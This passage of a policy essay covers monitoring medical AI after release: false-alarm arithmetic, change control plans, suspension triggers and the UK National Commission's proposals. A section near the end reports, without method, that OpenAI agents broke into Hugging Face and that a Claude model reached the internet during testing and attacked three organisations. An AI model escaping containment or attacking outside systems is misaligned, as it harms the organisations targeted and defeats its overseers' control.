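An authority that monitors many products will spend much of its time on false alarms. Suppose that an authority tests 1,600 products every month, roughly the number of AI devices the FDA has authorised, and that 1% of them, or 16, have degraded. The test has the 87% power of the pooled ten-hospital test and a false-alarm rate of 5%. (The pooled test's own rate was 4%, but 5% is the usual limit.) The authority can then expect

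true alarms = 16 × 0.87 ≈ 14

false alarms = 1,584 × 0.05 ≈ 79

Only 15% of the alarms are real, even though the test is good. Sound products far outnumber degraded ones, so even a small false alarm rate among sound products produces most of the alarms.

The authority can demand a second positive test or raise the threshold. The table assumes that sensitivity has dropped from 90% to 80% in the degraded products and that each test uses 100 bleeds.

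| Rule | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Average time to catch a degraded product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One positive test | 14 | 79 | 15% | 1.1 months |
| Stricter threshold (18 misses) | 12 | 16 | 42% | 1.4 months |
| Very strict threshold (20 misses) | 9 | 3 | 73% | 1.9 months |
| Positive tests two months in a row | 12 | 4 | 75% | 2.5 months |
| Positive test, then a second sample from the same month | 12 | 4 | 75% | 1.3 months |

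Waiting for a second bad month removes nearly all the false alarms, but adds about 1.3 months to the average delay. At 100 bleeds a month, each degraded product would miss about 13 more bleeds in that time than it should. Checking a second sample from the same month removes just as many false alarms and adds only a few days. Hospital staff would have some extra work, but only for the 93 products that raised an alarm.

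These figures assume the false alarms are due to chance. If 20 of the 79 had a lasting cause, such as an influx of patients with bleeds that are hard to see, a second sample would trigger those 20 alarms again, along with about three of the other 59. The authority would then have 12 true alarms and 23 false ones, so it would still need to investigate the cause before blaming the software.

The version history can help the regulator decide which alarms to investigate first. Suppose that 100 of the 1,600 products were updated that month and that half of the 16 degraded products are among them. The updated products would produce about seven true alarms and five false ones. The other 1,500 would also produce about seven true alarms, but with 75 false ones.

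### Agreeing on changes in advance

Vendors can foresee many of their updates, so an authority can decide beforehand which ones need fresh approval. For medical AI, the usual tool is a predetermined change control plan. *Summary Minutes Sixth Meeting of National Commission* (2026), from the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, a British advisory body, describes it as a plan proposed by the manufacturer that specifies certain modifications and the methods for making and controlling them. The FDA also authorises such plans, in which the manufacturer describes the changes, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time.

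A plan for the bleed detector might let the vendor retrain it on images from new scanners, as long as sensitivity drops by no more than two points. Each retrained version should be compared with the one the authority first approved, so that small permitted losses can't add up.

The test must also be large enough to detect the loss that the plan forbids. With 300 bleeds, the margin of error on a sensitivity of 84% is about four points. Running both versions on the same scans narrows the margin, because only the scans where they disagree affect the comparison. The authority should keep some test scans secret, as with a chatbot's test questions. A new purpose or a new group of patients, such as children, should still require a full application.

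A change control plan covers the vendor's changes to the product, but the product can also get worse because its surroundings change. The authority and the vendor can agree on automatic triggers for responding to that kind of decline. In the pooled test, 16 misses in 100 bleeds might start a review, and 25 might suspend the product until a named official lifts the suspension.

A sound product would rarely reach 25 misses by chance. Across 1,600 such products, the trigger would cause about one false suspension every four years. If a product's sensitivity fell from 90% to 70%, the trigger would have an 89% chance of suspending it in the first month, but the chance would be only 13% if sensitivity fell to 80%, so the authority also needs the lower trigger.

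Automatic suspension removes the temptation to delay action on a popular product. It also gives the vendor a stronger reason to dispute or hide misses, so missing records should trigger a review too. Hospitals need a fallback they can use as soon as the tool is suspended, and an official should be able to lift the suspension quickly if a corrupted file triggered it.

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has explored monitoring and change control together, which makes sense because monitoring data can show whether a permitted change went well. Its *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* reports on a session with people from industry, clinical practice and regulation, but is not MHRA policy.

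### The UK's National Commission

The MHRA set up the National Commission in September 2025 to advise it on new rules for AI in healthcare. The Commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) presents four main proposals:

- New AI models would begin with a staged authorisation, like the L-plates on a British learner driver's car. Hospitals would use them under close supervision until they had performed well enough to earn fuller authorisation.
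- AI medical devices would be subject to continuous monitoring throughout their working lives.
- Members of the public could look up safety information on a particular device, including adverse incidents.
- The MHRA would get stronger enforcement powers.

The Commission also wants more regular performance reports and a process for manufacturers to report declining performance, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. Manufacturers that break the law could face fines, and contracts would set out which risks the manufacturer controls and which the hospital controls. The MHRA will be able to compare products only if the performance reports use common measures.

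Coates (2026) writes in *Tougher UK penalties proposed for AI health firms over safety breaches* that healthcare providers and the public could get early warnings sooner. Faster warnings could protect patients, but if only 15% of first alarms are real, publishing all of them would damage the reputations of many sound products. The MHRA could tell the hospitals concerned at once and publish after a second sample, unless the possible harm is too serious to delay publication.

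#### Evidence and reactions

More than 12,000 people contributed evidence, including 761 individuals and organisations that answered a formal call. HTN reports that 73% of those respondents disagreed that the current rules are sufficient to ensure safety and performance, and 65% wanted more done on surveillance after release. But the respondents chose to take part, and MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence* (2026) states that its summary draws no conclusions about how well the present system performs. Among patients and the public, 34% wanted "significant reform" and 35% wanted a complete overhaul.

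The Health Foundation, a British charity, also held workshops with 78 members of the public in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York. The participants' top priority was accuracy, and they considered human oversight a critical condition for using AI. All this is good evidence that people want monitoring, but it isn't evidence of how often medical AI gets worse in use, which the MHRA would need to know to plan for false alarms.

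Industry groups mostly welcomed the report, though they stressed that rules should be predictable and proportionate to risk. One industry organisation had told the Commission that surveillance should be proactive instead of relying on incident reports, while another warned that heavy regulation could hold back useful products. The head of Newton's Tree, which sells continuous monitoring, called it "exactly right".

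HSSIB, England's health safety investigation body, also supported the recommendations. It reports in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026) that it has begun investigating the use of ambient voice technology in hospitals. This is a useful subject because monitoring limited to medical devices would miss products meant only to transcribe or summarise consultations for a clinician to review, which are not medical devices under MHRA guidance.

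Medical Protection, which supports doctors facing legal claims, was disappointed that the Commission made no specific recommendations on updating product liability law, according to Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*. The organisation fears that doctors may take the blame for software errors.

#### What the government has decided

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026. The MHRA will issue draft guidance on managing changes to AI devices by the end of December and consult on how to classify them in 2027, according to its *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026). A full plan with timelines and responsibilities is due by spring 2027, so it may be some time before the MHRA can use new powers to impose fines.

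The most immediate step is the third phase of AI Airlock, a programme in which the MHRA works with companies on real products before it settles the rules. This phase will test ways to monitor devices after release, and the MHRA planned to select the first companies in November. It would be a good opportunity to try seeded cases and second samples, and to measure how many alarms are false.

### The EU and the escaped agents

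The European Commission is dealing with confirmed incidents rather than a statistical signal. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. As far as the public record shows, the Commission learned of both incidents from the companies' disclosures, not from monitoring.

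The EU's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after finding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relies on a Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The office also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisations in the EU, Stanciuc reports.

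In early December, the European Commission was still assessing the replies but could open a formal investigation within weeks. The companies could face fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, despite the AI Act's exemption for research. If the Commission takes that view, the case may depend more on what the companies did to foresee the break-ins than on the break-ins themselves.

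Five months is a long time to spend only asking questions. Part of the delay was unavoidable because the AI Office's enforcement powers only began on 2 August. An authority in this position should order the company on the first day to keep its records, since this takes little effort and lost logs may be impossible to replace.

The authority also has to avoid discouraging disclosure. If a company that discloses an incident gets a large fine and one that stays silent gets none, other companies will probably say less. The authority could reduce the fine for prompt and complete disclosure and raise it for omissions like Cruise's.

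### Staff and money

False alarms largely determine how many people an authority needs. If one analyst takes three days to check each alarm, 93 alarms a month will take 279 working days, or about 14 full-time staff. If the authority instead spends half a day per alarm arranging a second sample, and this leaves 16 alarms that each need a ten-day investigation, it would need about ten staff. They would spend most of their time on products that probably have a fault.

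Collecting the data may take more work than analysing it. If a hospital employee needs three minutes per scan to fill in the requested fields, 72 scans a month take 3.6 hours. A hospital with 20 such products would need 72 hours a month, or nearly half a full-time job. Jennifer Dixon, the Health Foundation's chief executive, said the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to use and monitor AI safely. Hospitals could reduce the work by having their computer systems fill in most of the fields, but this would first need funding.

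The UK government has endorsed monitoring more readily than it has promised long-term money for it. In March 2025 it accepted only "in principle" a recommendation for a "long-term funding commitment" to the MHRA for regulating medical AI, according to HTN's *Government accepts 15 recommendations on the regulation of AI* (2025). AI Airlock has since received three more years of funding, which helps develop methods but is not a permanent budget for monitoring every device. A compulsory yearly fee from vendors, based on use, would provide steadier income.

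### Does monitoring excuse weak approval?

One objection to the whole approach of staged authorisation is that a regulator that expects to catch problems later may let weaker products onto the market. Patients would then take part in a test that should have been done before release. The British Commission itself says that the system must keep out technologies that are "unsafe, ineffective or not yet ready" (National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026)). Monitoring can't do that, because it begins only once people are using the product.

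In the US, the FDA can grant a drug accelerated approval on early evidence, on condition that the company runs another trial afterwards. Some companies finished these trials years late, and in 2022 Congress let the FDA require that a trial be under way before approval. Follow-up studies of medical AI could also run late, especially once hospitals have reorganised their work around a product and would find it hard to give up.

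Some harms, such as missed breast cancers, also take too long to appear in a short supervised period, and others are too rare. If a model seriously harms one patient in 1,000, there is a 37% chance that the first 1,000 patients will include no such case. A 95% chance of seeing at least one would require about 3,000 patients.

The main counterargument is that stricter approval can't replace monitoring, because no test before release covers later updates. Long trials also harm patients by delaying their access to a useful tool. If a product mostly helps and its faults show up quickly, releasing it earlier under close supervision may well be safer.

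The objection is therefore strongest where a company could have obtained the evidence before release. A vendor can test a bleed detector on stored scans and then run it silently in a few hospitals, as in Geneva, without exposing any patient to its mistakes. A regulator should require both tests before it grants a provisional authorisation. It should also limit the number of patients, specify what evidence the company must produce during the supervised period, and let the authorisation expire on a fixed date unless the company has delivered that evidence. Delay would then count against the company, and the regulator could remove the product without having to prove harm.

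Vendors may challenge such decisions in court. The Commission's minutes record a suggestion for faster ways to settle disputes, so that long court cases don't disrupt early access. These should work just as quickly when the regulator wants to end that access.
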